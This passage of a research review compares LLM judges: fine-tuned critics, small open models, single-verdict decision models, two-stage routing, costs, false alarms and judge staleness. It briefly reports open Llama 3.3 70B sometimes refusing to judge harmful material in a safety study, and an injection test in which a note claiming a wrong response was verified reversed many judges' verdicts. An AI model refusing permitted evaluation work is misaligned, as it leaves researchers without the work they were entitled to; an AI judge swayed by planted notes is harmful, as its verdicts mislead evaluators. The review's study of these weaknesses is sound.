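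Qian and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen3-14B on about 8,500 discussions, keeping only those that ended in the right verdict. They then trained it with RL, using separate rewards for the outcome, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and its format. The judge is penalized when its discussion overturns a correct majority verdict. During training, any reward that falls short of its target gains weight, so training stops focusing on the format once the judge has learned it.

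| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, untuned | 63.1% | 84.5% | 73.6% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, no judge training | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% | 42.9% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 63.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 41.7% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 65.8% | 90.5% | 74.5% | 40.5% |
| JudgePanel 14B | 74.5% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 45.6% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that judge-specialised models do not consistently beat general ones, even at 70B. The two 70B critics are clearly better than untuned Llama-3.3-70B on RewardBench. On the other benchmarks they are level with it or slightly ahead, except on PPE, where Skywork-Critic is behind. The distilled model, a Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning examples, beats both critics on every benchmark except RewardBench, where it trails by less than a point. The critics date from 2024 and the distilled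 model from 2025, so the comparison is better evidence that general models caught up quickly than that judge training is useless.

JudgePanel is evidence that training still helps. It raised Qwen3-14B from 86.2% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 72.3% to 87.5% on RM-Bench. Most of the RM-Bench gain came from SFT, which reached 83.8% with panel discussions and 77.6% with explanations from a single model. RL was easier to get wrong, since leaving out any one of the rewards for discussion, efficiency or format put the final judge below the SFT-only version on RewardBench. The comparison includes no proprietary judge, so it can't show whether JudgePanel matches frontier models, though JudgePanel's JudgeBench score is well below what Cao and colleagues measured for Kimi-K3.

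Another example from Qian and colleagues shows that a filter based on verdicts can let false arguments through. Two short programs have to find the fewest steps that reduce a number to zero, where each step subtracts a power of two plus a second number. Response A lacks a necessary check. If both numbers are 3, it answers "one step", although the smallest amount a step can subtract is 4. The panel correctly chose Response B, and one member changed its verdict during the discussion. It did so because of an argument that Response A mishandles negative values, which Response A explicitly excludes. Qian and colleagues present this as a case of discussion correcting a mistake. The discussion would pass the filter despite the false argument because the verdict was right.

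### A one-point lead over GPT-5.2

*Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (Together AI, February 2026) claims that a fine-tuned open model can judge better than a recent frontier model. Together AI trained gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, on 5,407 pairs from RewardBench 2. On held-out examples, the model's score rose from 57.9% to 62.6%, compared with 61.6% for GPT-5.2. Together AI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the fine-tuning service it used and hosts the open models it recommends.

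The held-out set has 297 examples. The tuned model got 186 right and GPT-5.2 got 183, so the lead is three examples. The standard error of a score p on n examples is

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √[0.62 × 0.38 / 297] ≈ 0.028

which puts a 95% margin of about 5.5 points on either side of each score. Treating the two scores as independent, the margin on their difference is about 7.8 points, nearly eight times the lead. Because both judges saw the same examples, the true margin may be smaller, but this can't rescue the claim. In the most favourable case, the judges differed on only three examples and the tuned model won all of them. A fair coin would produce a sweep that one-sided, for one judge or the other, a quarter of the time. With independent scores, it would take about 18,000 examples to establish a one-point lead, far more than RewardBench 2 contains.

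Together AI's other results weaken the case for tuning. Untuned Qwen3-235B also got 186 right, and the same training lowered its score to 182. Among the untuned models, GPT-5.2 picked the worse response least often, 43 times, compared with 63 for Qwen3-235B and 57 for gpt-oss-120b. But 71 ties lowered its score, and Together AI attributes them to sensitivity to order. Excluding ties, GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time and the two open models about 75%.

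Together AI also used DPO differently from how it is used to train critics like EvalPlanner. Each of its pairs contains a good and a bad answer to a user's question, rather than a correct and an incorrect judgment, so the model was trained to give better answers but never to compare two. The 14 extra examples it got right may be a real improvement, depending on how many verdicts changed in each direction, but the test was in-domain for the tuned model and not for GPT-5.2.

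## The case for untuned open models and mixed arrangements, and what verdicts cost

The third position is that most judging needs neither a specialist nor a frontier model. Untuned open models did well in several of the comparisons above. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 on three of four older test sets, and Qwen3-32B matched o3 on average over five newer benchmarks. Proponents of this position use an untuned open model for routine verdicts and pay for a frontier judge only when a verdict is doubtful. Whether this works depends on how often the cheaper judge is wrong and whether users can detect its errors.

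### How well small general models judge

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models as judges. The models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and none had been trained to judge. Two models, one of them also a judge, each answered 32,412 questions on maths, science and general reasoning, and every judge marked all 64,824 answers as correct or incorrect. Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) agreed with an oracle on 89.55% of the answers, Qwen3-14B on 89.51%, and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) on 88.22%.

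The oracle was an ordinary program that extracted the final answer from each student's response and compared it with the known correct answer. It compared numbers arithmetically, formulas algebraically and multiple-choice answers by letter. The judges also saw the correct answer, and their prompt told them to compare only the final answers. This task is much easier than JudgeBench, where a judge has to work out for itself which response is right. About 68% of the students' answers were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored about 68%.

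Maths was easier to judge than commonsense. As a judge, Phi-4 scored 98.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 79.5% on HellaSwag, where the student picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Laddha and colleagues explain that a judge can settle a maths answer by matching a number, while judging a commonsense answer takes more understanding.

This explanation is only partly convincing, because the judges already had the right letter for every HellaSwag question. Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% on that set, whether they could write 10 tokens or 8,192. Mistakes by the oracle, such as picking the wrong letter out of a long response, seem a likelier cause of such similar scores than a lack of commonsense in all three models. Laddha and colleagues report how often the oracle found an answer, but not how often it found the one the student meant.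 If the oracle made such mistakes, 89.55% understates Phi-4's accuracy.

Phi-4 was a less reliable judge when there was no answer to match. On 80 MT-Bench conversations, its scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.21 with those of two much larger open models, which put it ninth of the 16. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57. But on 1,600 news summaries scored by people, Phi-4 came first with 0.52. Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation does not require large proprietary models. Their results support this for checking answers against a key, but the researchers did not test any proprietary judges or fine-tuned critics.

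Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, did compare general and specialised models. They wrote criteria for eight tasks, such as spotting a response that could harm a brand's reputation, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. They measured the judges by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of flagged responses that deserved a flag, and the recall R is the share of deserving responses that the judge flagged. All five specialised models averaged below an untuned Qwen2.5-7B with a plain prompt. Prometheus 2 7B, which its developers had built to follow custom criteria, beat Qwen only at spotting personal information.

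Four of the five specialised models were safety filters with fixed labels, not designed to follow custom criteria, so Prometheus 2 was the only real critic. It had to give yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores from 1 to 5, and it had no reference answers. Biskupski and Kleber suggest both as reasons for its poor results. The test was also small, with 534 items labelled by one person. It confirms that a 7B critic from 2024 adapts badly to new formats but provides no evidence about critics trained with reinforcement learning since then.

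Qwen2.5-7B was weaker at explaining its verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber rated 80% to 86% of its explanations as high quality, compared with up to 98% for GPT-4o and the open 32B model QwQ. Some of Qwen2.5-7B's explanations were too general or did not fit the verdict. A small untuned model may therefore be good enough for counting failures but not for explaining them.

### Decision models

A decision model reads a text and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and gives its verdict as a probability for each answer, without writing anything. For the two responses about the cube, it might return 0.93 for A and 0.07 for B. The company TypeSafe introduced the first of these models, Jev, in September 2026, and other developers soon released open models that work the same way. Decision models are specialised in making decisions, though not necessarily in judging responses. The training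 data for one open model, Kev-4B, included no human preferences.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares 14 decision models with generative judges, which write their verdicts as text. The table gives results for four of the decision models on pairs from JudgeBench and on a sample of RewardBench 2. For the columns marked "with reference", GPT-5.6 first wrote a short answer to each question, and the decision model only had to judge whether a response agreed with it.

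| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, with reference | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench 2, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 81.8% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 91.4% | 81.7% | 75.4% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 (open) | 81.1% | 93.1% | 76.3% | 79.8% |
| Kev-4B (open) | 66.6% | 88.0% | 57.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | – | 82.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | – | 87.8% | – |
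| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | – | 88.5% | – |

Five of the 14 decision models, including the first three in the table, were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on all five benchmarks where Subramanian compared them. The gaps were as wide as 6.6 points, so tests of this size could have missed real differences. The decision models also differed from one another by 18 points on JudgeBench.

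Decision models fall behind when a judge has to work something out. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version of Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 when judging the quality of chat responses, the handling of harmful requests, and whether evidence supported an answer. It trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles. A human reviewer who could not see the labels or the judges' verdicts reviewed the 69 JudgeBench items on which the two disagreed, and sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one.

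The lack of reasoning seems to explain more of this than small size does. Subramanian tested Qwen3.5-4B, a general model built on the same base as Kev-4B, as a judge and let it reason before giving a verdict. It scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 66.6% for Kev-4B, but took about two minutes per verdict on a laptop, while Kev-4B took 0.7 seconds.

Jev was also weaker on long texts, scoring 70.8% against 81.3% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Some decision models are also easy to fool. Subramanian added a note to the wrong response in each pair, telling the evaluator that someone had verified it as correct. The note reversed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts and 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's, but none of DReX-Max's.

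A reference answer removes most of the gap on questions with one correct answer. Given a reference, 11 of the 14 decision models scored 90.3% to 93.4% on JudgeBench, about as well as the reasoning judges. GPT-5.6 had already done the hard part by solving the problem, which left the decision model a task like the one in *SLMJURY*. References are less useful for questions with many good answers. On RewardBench 2, they lowered the scores of Jev and DReX-Max. Kev-4B fell to 28% with a reference on that benchmark's instruction-following questions, because matching the final answer is weak evidence that a response kept to a word limit.

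References save the most money when many responses share one question. Subramanian had judges pick the best of 16 responses to problems with a single correct answer. Jev with a reference picked a correct response for 90.8% of the problems, at $0.0051 per problem. GPT-5.6 with reasoning, scoring each response itself, reached 91.2% at $0.0827 per problem.

### Passing doubtful cases to a frontier judge

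Because a decision model returns probabilities, the user can accept every verdict whose probability reaches a chosen threshold and send the rest to a frontier judge. This only works if the model is more likely to be right when its confidence is higher, which was generally true of Jev. Li and colleagues found that Jev was right on 55.1% of items when its confidence was below 0.6, and on 97.8% when its confidence was 1.

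Their results for a threshold of 0.9, on 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and the factuality test HaluEval, show where the benefit comes from.

| Jev's confidence | Items | Jev correct | GPT-6 Astra correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

Paying for GPT-6 on the first group would gain nothing. Using Jev for the first group and GPT-6 for the second gives an accuracy of

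(3,744 × 94.7% + 1,106 × 75.0%) / 4,850 ≈ 90.2%

compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone and 88.5% for Jev alone. GPT-6 has to judge only 23% of the items.

Li and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they fixed the threshold in advance and applied it to 1,610 new pairs. The two-stage arrangement sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6, cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for everything, and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. It saved less on two further sets of harder pairs, where Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. On those sets, the arrangement matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent it 74% of the pairs, which saved only a quarter of the fee.

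Subramanian's results with Opus 5.5 as the second judge follow the same pattern. On LLMBar, which tests instruction-following, the open pplx-decider passed 17% of pairs to Opus, and the two together matched Opus alone at 91.7% for about a fifth of the cost. On JudgeBench, it passed on 41% and the pair reached 91.5%, against 94.4% for Opus alone. Kev-4B was much less useful as a first judge because its confidence was a weaker predictor of whether it was right. It passed 80% of the LLMBar pairs to Opus, and the combined result was still about a point below Opus alone.

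A threshold that works on one kind of material may fail on another. On RewardBench 2, Subramanian's threshold for Jev let every verdict through because the items used to set it were not representative. Li and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 items from the user's own material and setting the threshold cautiously to allow for sampling error. In their simulations, this reduced the risk from about 45% to about 5% that accuracy would drop by more than two points.

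No threshold can catch an error that the first judge makes with full confidence, and the second judge might not correct it anyway. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three LLM judges on 84 questions that one decision model had confidently gotten wrong. The LLM judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors were independent.

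### The price of 100,000 verdicts

Hosted models charge by the token, at one rate for the text they read and a higher one for the text they write. The fee for N verdicts is

N × (a · t_in + b · t_out)

where t_in and t_out are the tokens read and written per verdict, and a and b are the prices per token. Subramanian records list prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. If each verdict takes 1,000 tokens of reading and 500 of writing, 100,000 verdicts cost $400 + $1,000 = $1,400. Cutting the writing to 10 tokens brings the total down to $420. Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 and $0.50, would do the longer version for $35.

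Actual token use is harder to predict, since reasoning models write more on some questions than on others. Li and colleagues measured the fees for 120 verdicts per model at the list prices of the time. The table scales their figures to 100,000 verdicts.

| Arrangement | Fee for 100,000 verdicts | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,218 | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, an open model on a hosted service | $23 to $43 | 88.9% | 71.1% |
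| Jev | $4 | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| Jev, with GPT-6 Astra for doubtful pairs | about $500 | – | – |

The last row applies the 41% from the stricter test. Jev's fee is tiny, so the pairs that went to GPT-6 must have cost about 30% more each than the average pair. With material like RewardBench, where the arrangement cost 27% of GPT-6's fee, the total would be about $330, and with the hardest sets it would be about $900. All the reasoning models in the table ran at low effort, and none of the judges wrote an explanation. A team that wants written feedback would pay more and could not get it from Jev.

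GPT-OSS 120B costs less than 1/28 as much as GPT-6 Astra. It scores 3.6 points lower on RewardBench, a gap many users would accept, but 22 points lower on JudgeBench. Stronger open models, such as Kimi-K3, do much better on JudgeBench, so the table understates how well an open judge can do on hard questions.

A fine-tuned critic is cheap to run but has a fixed cost K, which covers the labels, the computing time for training and the staff. It pays for itself after

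K / (c_frontier − c_critic)

verdicts, where each c is the cost of one verdict. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers charged 30 cents per comparison in 2023. At that rate, labelling 5,407 pairs, the number Together AI trained on, would cost about $1,620. If the critic costs as much to run as GPT-OSS 120B, each verdict saves about 1.2 cents compared with GPT-6 Astra, so the labels alone take about 137,000 verdicts to pay off. Training and staff costs push the figure higher. Every retraining with fresh labels adds another fixed cost, while the 100 labels for a two-stage threshold would cost $30 at the same rate.

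Developers can avoid most of the labelling cost by building pairs of responses in which they already know the better one, as Whitehouse and colleagues did for J1. But a fine-tuned critic costs no less per verdict than an untuned open model of the same size, so only better accuracy can justify the training. MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools, decided against fine-tuning an open model as its judge. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the expected benefit was too uncertain to justify the upfront investment.

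### Version changes and private data

MagicSchool instead relied on hosted proprietary judges, and ran into the problem that the developers of Prometheus had warned about in 2023. One judge, which checked responses for factual accuracy, normally passed 97% of them. When the vendor upgraded the model behind it, the pass rate fell to 11% in a single day. The responses had not got worse, but Rohlfs and colleagues had to spend time investigating to confirm this.

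With a downloaded model, this can't happen unless the user changes the weights. A fixed version name on a hosted service gives weaker protection. Li and colleagues ran Jev on the same 350 JudgeBench pairs in two rounds, and seven verdicts changed, though the number of correct verdicts changed by only one. Subramanian could not tell from the service which tier of GPT-5.6 had answered, and had to assume one to calculate the cost.

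A hosted service may also not offer the model a user needs. Li and colleagues wanted to include Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 in their comparison but could not get them from their hosting company. Because the weights were public, they ran both models on their own machines. Users of a proprietary judge cannot do this if the developer withdraws the model.

Open weights protect private data only if the user runs the model locally, since with a hosted model the hosting provider still receives every response to be judged. Fairly small organisations can run judges locally. Laddha and colleagues ran their 14B judges on two graphics processors of a type introduced in 2017. Local users pay for the hardware even when it is idle, so local judging makes most sense for a steady flow of verdicts or for data that must stay on site.

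Content filters are another reason to run a judge locally, particularly for safety work. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini from their study because filters blocked prompts containing the harmful material the judges had to assess. A local model avoids the service's filter but may still refuse on its own, as the open Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did.

### False alarms when failures are rare

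MagicSchool uses 21 judges, each with its own rubric for one kind of failure, such as ignoring a student's distress or flattering poor work. Analysts review the responses the judges flag. MagicSchool's products have separate safeguards that act in real time, so a missed flag delays a fix rather than exposing a student directly.

When most responses are fine, even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. If a share p of responses are real failures, and the judge flags a share R of the failures and a share f of the good responses, its precision is

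P = pR / (pR + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one response in 1,000 is a failure, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of the good responses. Out of 100,000 responses, it flags 100 failures and 999 good responses, so its precision is 9%. Because recall is already perfect, only reducing false alarms can raise precision. Cutting them to 0.1% of good responses raises it to 50%.

Benchmarks with many failures hide this problem. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests judges on records of what AI agents did, includes an 8B judge that caught 99% of the faults, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Its F1 was still 0.852. A judge that flags everything would get that score if about three quarters of the test cases contained faults. If only 5% of cases contained faults, the same judge's precision would be about 5%.

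At MagicSchool, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second LLM judge reviewed all of the flags and did not confirm 94% of them. Rohlfs and colleagues then tested the judges on 2,482 invented cases designed to be difficult. All 21 judges checked every case and raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. Two judges produced about 60% of the flags. One looked for shallow answers and flagged 55% of the cases, and the other looked for signs of AI-style writing and flagged 44%.

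They made three changes. The first was to repeat verdicts. A judge now reads the same case up to five times, depending on the criterion, and flags it only if every verdict is a fail. Checking stops at the first pass, so most cases still need only one call. If a judge wrongly failed a good response 10% of the time, and each verdict were independent, three verdicts would cut the false alarms to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In practice, three verdicts instead of one reduced the flags from three of the most safety-critical judges by only about 40%, which suggests that the same model with the same rubric tends to repeat its mistakes. (Rohlfs and colleagues thought about combining different models, but decided that managing them would be too complicated.)

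The second change was to choose a model for each criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best for most questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 was best for maths and structural checks. The cheaper Haiku 4.5 was good enough for one judge, which checks whether a chatbot steers students back to their task.

The third was to rewrite the rubrics so that judges fail a response only for a clear and serious problem. Under the old flattery rubric, for example, judges had to fail any response with three phrases of excessive praise close together. They counted the phrases and flagged warm responses that also corrected the student's work. The new rubric requires at least five such phrases, and the praise must be obvious on a first reading and crowd out the teaching.

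After these changes, 43 of the 88 flags were correct, a precision of 48.9%. Repeated verdicts and the choice of models both contributed, but Rohlfs and colleagues think the result was mostly due to the rewritten rubrics. Five of the judges still give a single verdict. One of those, which checks whether the language suits the student's grade, went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none.

The improvement is probably smaller on new material, because Rohlfs and colleagues adjusted the judges on the same 2,482 cases they used to measure it. They also had people check all 88 of the later flags, but only the earlier flags that fixed rules had not already settled. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 were for cut-off or badly formed responses. All 20 flags from the judge that looks for incomplete answers were false.

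Stricter conditions for a flag can also make a judge miss real failures. If a judge catches a failure 95% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, requiring five unanimous verdicts lowers the catch rate to 77%. To guard against this, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 responses with obvious failures and required the most safety-critical judges to catch every one meant for them. They rejected one version of the student safety rubric because it passed a response that answered a homework question and ignored the student's message that "everything is falling apart". In the end, all 21 judges caught every obvious failure in their own set. The number of milder failures they now miss is unknown. Rohlfs and colleagues warn that the unanimity rule would be unsuitable for moderating conversations in real time.

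## Whether a fine-tuned critic keeps its accuracy on newer models and unseen questions

A fine-tuned critic learns from the responses of existing models but often grades models released later, which may write differently and make subtler mistakes. This may partly explain why the 7B JudgeLRM critic, trained on 2023 data, did badly on newer benchmarks, but those benchmarks also differed from its training data in their questions and format. Singh et al. (ICLR 2026) separately varied the questions and the models that answered them.

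### Separating questions from responses

They treat each input to a pairwise judge as a question from one distribution, Q, and two responses from another, R:

X = Q × R × R

A new generator changes R and a new task changes Q. Keeping Q fixed while changing R imitates the release of a better generator.

To find weak and strong generators, Singh and colleagues had nine open models answer problems from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, with 20 attempts per problem. Four models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B) were right 17% to 26% of the time. The other five (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-3-12B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B) scored 42% to 50%. The models fell into the same two groups on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

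The weak group represents today's generators and the strong group their successors, but this split only roughly follows the models' release dates. Ministral-8B, in the weak group, came out a month after the two Qwen2.5 models in the strong group, and less than a year separates the oldest model from the newest. The study is therefore better evidence about stronger generators than about later ones.

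As in JudgeBench, each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer from the same generator. The weak and strong sets use the same questions, so neither has harder problems. Singh and colleagues trained judges from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on judgments written by GPT-4o, using SFT, DPO or a combination of the two. They never trained a judge on responses from its own base model. Each training set had about 70,000 pairs for DeepScaleR and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro. For MMLU-Pro, they trained only the two Mistral models.

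### The four measures, worked out for one judge

Write Acc_t(J_r) for the consistent accuracy, on responses of type t, of a judge trained on responses of type r. The study's main measures are differences between such scores:

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

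QuestionGen = Acc_t,unseen(J_t) − Acc_t,seen(J_t)

FutureProof measures how much an old judge's score changes when it judges responses from stronger generators. RefreshAdvantage measures how much better a judge trained on those stronger responses scores on them than the old judge does. BackCompatibility compares the same two judges on the old responses. All three metrics use questions that were not in the training data. QuestionGen compares a judge's score on those unseen questions with its score on training questions with newly generated responses.

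The table gives the consistent accuracy of Ministral-8B on DeepScaleR, untuned and after training with SFT and DPO combined.

| Training responses | Weak, seen questions | Weak, unseen questions | Strong, seen questions | Strong, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 33.87 | 33.81 | 28.72 | 29.14 |
| Weak | 61.39 | 56.72 | 56.41 | 53.26 |
| Strong | 62.25 | 58.82 | 67.30 | 60.86 |

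For this judge,

FutureProof = 53.26 − 56.72 = −3.46

RefreshAdvantage = 60.86 − 53.26 = +7.60

BackCompatibility = 58.82 − 56.72 = +2.10

QuestionGen = 56.72 − 61.39 = −4.67 on weak responses, and 60.86 − 67.30 = −6.44 on strong ones

The old judge scored 3.5 points lower on responses from the stronger generators. A judge trained on those responses instead scored 7.6 points higher on them than the old judge did, and slightly higher on the old responses.

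### Results for all the judges

On DeepScaleR, all nine judges trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on strong responses helped every judge, by 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT alone and by 4.0 to 7.6 points when the recipe included DPO. With 2,500 test pairs, each score has a 95% margin of error of about two points, so the gains from SFT alone may be noise.

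The retrained judges scored between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better on old responses than judges trained on those responses. Replacing an old critic with a retrained one therefore loses little accuracy on older generators.

Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6-point gain to the 24B judge trained with DPO, and conclude that retraining helps larger judges more. But in their raw scores, that judge gained 4.4 points, almost the same as the 4.3 points gained by the 8B Ministral judge trained with DPO. The 7.6-point gain was for the 8B judge in the table above. On MMLU-Pro, the larger judge did gain slightly more with every recipe.

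The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong responses and gained 1.3 to 4.4 points from retraining. Singh and colleagues suggest that changing the generator matters less for knowledge questions than for long chains of mathematical reasoning.

### Staleness or difficulty

Stronger generators may make mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot, even on the same questions, so a negative FutureProof score does not prove that a judge is out of date. The untuned base models provide a control because they never trained on either set of pairs. Singh and colleagues list the base models' scores in an appendix but do not use them to interpret FutureProof.

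The table averages the DeepScaleR scores on unseen questions over the three untuned models and over the nine judges of each trained kind.

| Judges | Weak responses | Strong responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 35.1 | 31.6 | −3.5 |
| Trained on weak responses | 54.5 | 50.9 | −3.6 |
| Trained on strong responses | 53.4 | 55.0 | +1.6 |

The untuned models lost as much accuracy on the strong responses as the judges trained on weak responses did. On MMLU-Pro, the untuned models lost slightly more, an average of 1.4 points compared with 0.9. Greater difficulty could therefore explain the entire average drop. The comparison is imperfect because the untuned 8B models were not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they had less accuracy to lose.

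*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. In the study, 15 general models, none trained to judge, decided whether single answers were correct. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to maths problems but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

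Training judges on weak responses raised their average score almost as much on strong responses (19.3 points) as on weak ones (19.4 points). Training on strong responses raised scores on them by 23.3 points, so an old judge trained on weak responses had about five sixths of the benefit of a new one trained on strong ones.

Training a judge on the kinds of mistakes a generator makes helps it judge that generator's responses. Difficulty can't explain the remaining four points, since RefreshAdvantage compares two judges on the same test pairs. The strong responses also weren't better training data for every purpose, because the judges trained on them did about a point worse on weak responses. An old judge therefore misses an improvement that newer data would have brought, but its training doesn't make it worse at the new material.

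Later work bears on this only indirectly. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), five OpenAI models released between April 2024 and April 2025 re-scored 30 conversations that a newer Claude model had judged. The differences between judges followed their capability gradually, with no sudden change between training eras. This fits the view that a judge's ability matters more than its age, though the sample was small and the reference scores also came from a model. The study used only untuned judges, so it did not test what happens to a critic trained on old responses.

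### Continual training

A developer can train an existing critic further on new responses instead of starting again from the base model. Singh and colleagues tried this with the three DPO judges for DeepScaleR. They had already trained each judge for three epochs on the weak responses, and then trained it for one epoch on the strong ones. They conclude that continual training adapts judges to stronger responses well enough to remove most of the advantage of retraining from scratch.

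Their raw scores on strong responses to unseen questions contradict this.

| Base model | Old judge | Old judge with further training | Judge retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Further training clearly helped only the Llama judge, and all three judges stayed 3.7 to 4.3 points behind a judge retrained from scratch. The mistaken conclusion that further training caught up with retraining seems to come from a chart with values of 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7. Singh and colleagues read these values as the remaining lead of a judge retrained from scratch, but the raw scores show that they are the gains from further training over the old judge. The two near-zero values therefore mean that further training achieved almost nothing in those cases.

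FutureProof improved for all three judges, but a higher score can also mislead, because it can come from losing accuracy on the old material. Ministral-8B's score rose from −1.6 to −0.4 only because the judge got worse on weak responses.

This is a weak test of continual training in general. Training from scratch went through the strong responses three times and continual training only once, so longer continual training might close the gap. Loosening the limit on how far a judge could move from its starting point (β = 0.1 instead of 1.0) improved the Llama judge by another point but left the other two worse than before continual training. Singh and colleagues trained each judge from scratch on only one kind of response, which leaves open whether a mix of old and new responses would do better than either alone.

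### Unseen questions

The evidence that judges do worse on unseen questions is stronger. On DeepScaleR, judges scored lower on unseen questions than on new responses to training questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, with an average loss of 4.9 points. The largest loss was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B trained on strong responses with SFT and DPO combined. On MMLU-Pro, scores fell in all 12 comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.5 points.

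The unseen questions were not noticeably harder, since the untuned models' scores on the two sets of DeepScaleR questions differed by only 0.3 points on average. The loss must therefore come mostly from training. The judges had probably partly learned the answers to the training questions. GPT-4o's correct judgments would often have contained those answers, and a judge that has learned the answer can check a new response against it.

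Judges trained with SFT alone usually lost the fewest points on unseen questions, but in most cases they also scored lowest, so a small loss is no reason to prefer a judge. The 24B judge that lost 10.2 points still scored 71.1% on unseen questions, while the SFT version lost only 2.4 points but scored 47.7%.

Training a critic on a benchmark's questions is an advantage if those questions never change, much as having a saved reference answer is. It becomes a problem when developers test the critic on the questions it trained on and then use it on live requests. The test then overstates the critic's accuracy by about five points on material like DeepScaleR, even if every response in the test is new. Accuracy can fall much further when the format or criterion changes, as in Huang and colleagues' tests.

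### When to retrain

The study's results support retraining a critic when clearly stronger generators become available, if about four points of accuracy are worth the cost of new labels and, with these recipes, new judgments from a teacher such as GPT-4o. They don't support retraining at a fixed interval, such as every six months, because the study compared two levels of generator strength rather than a series of dates.

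A fall in accuracy does not reliably predict whether retraining will help. The Llama judge trained with SFT lost 4.1 points on strong responses and gained only 0.3 from retraining, while the Ministral judge trained with DPO lost 1.6 and gained 4.3. Comparing a retrained critic with the old one on the same new pairs would measure the benefit directly. The comparison would need more than the roughly 300 examples in Together AI's test, where a gain of four points could still be due to chance.

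A better base model may improve a judge's accuracy more than fresh training data does. With every recipe, the 24B judge trained on weak responses judged strong responses more accurately than both 8B judges trained on strong ones. With SFT and DPO combined, it scored 65.2%, compared with 60.9% and 59.3% for the 8B judges. A team already paying for retraining should therefore consider a stronger base model too.

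Companies that monitor their judges mostly adjust the prompt or rubric instead of the weights, but their rules for when to act could also apply to a critic. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Netflix that check short explanations of why a show was recommended. At least three people rate each of about 300 explanations a week, and the rubric needs adjusting if the judge's score falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. The standard deviation reflects disagreement among the raters, so the permitted range widens for harder samples, on which they disagree more. This deals with the same confusion between difficulty and staleness, though a standard deviation based on as few as three raters is very rough. The judge stayed within the range for all five weeks of the test, so the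 rule hasn't yet been tested on a failing judge.

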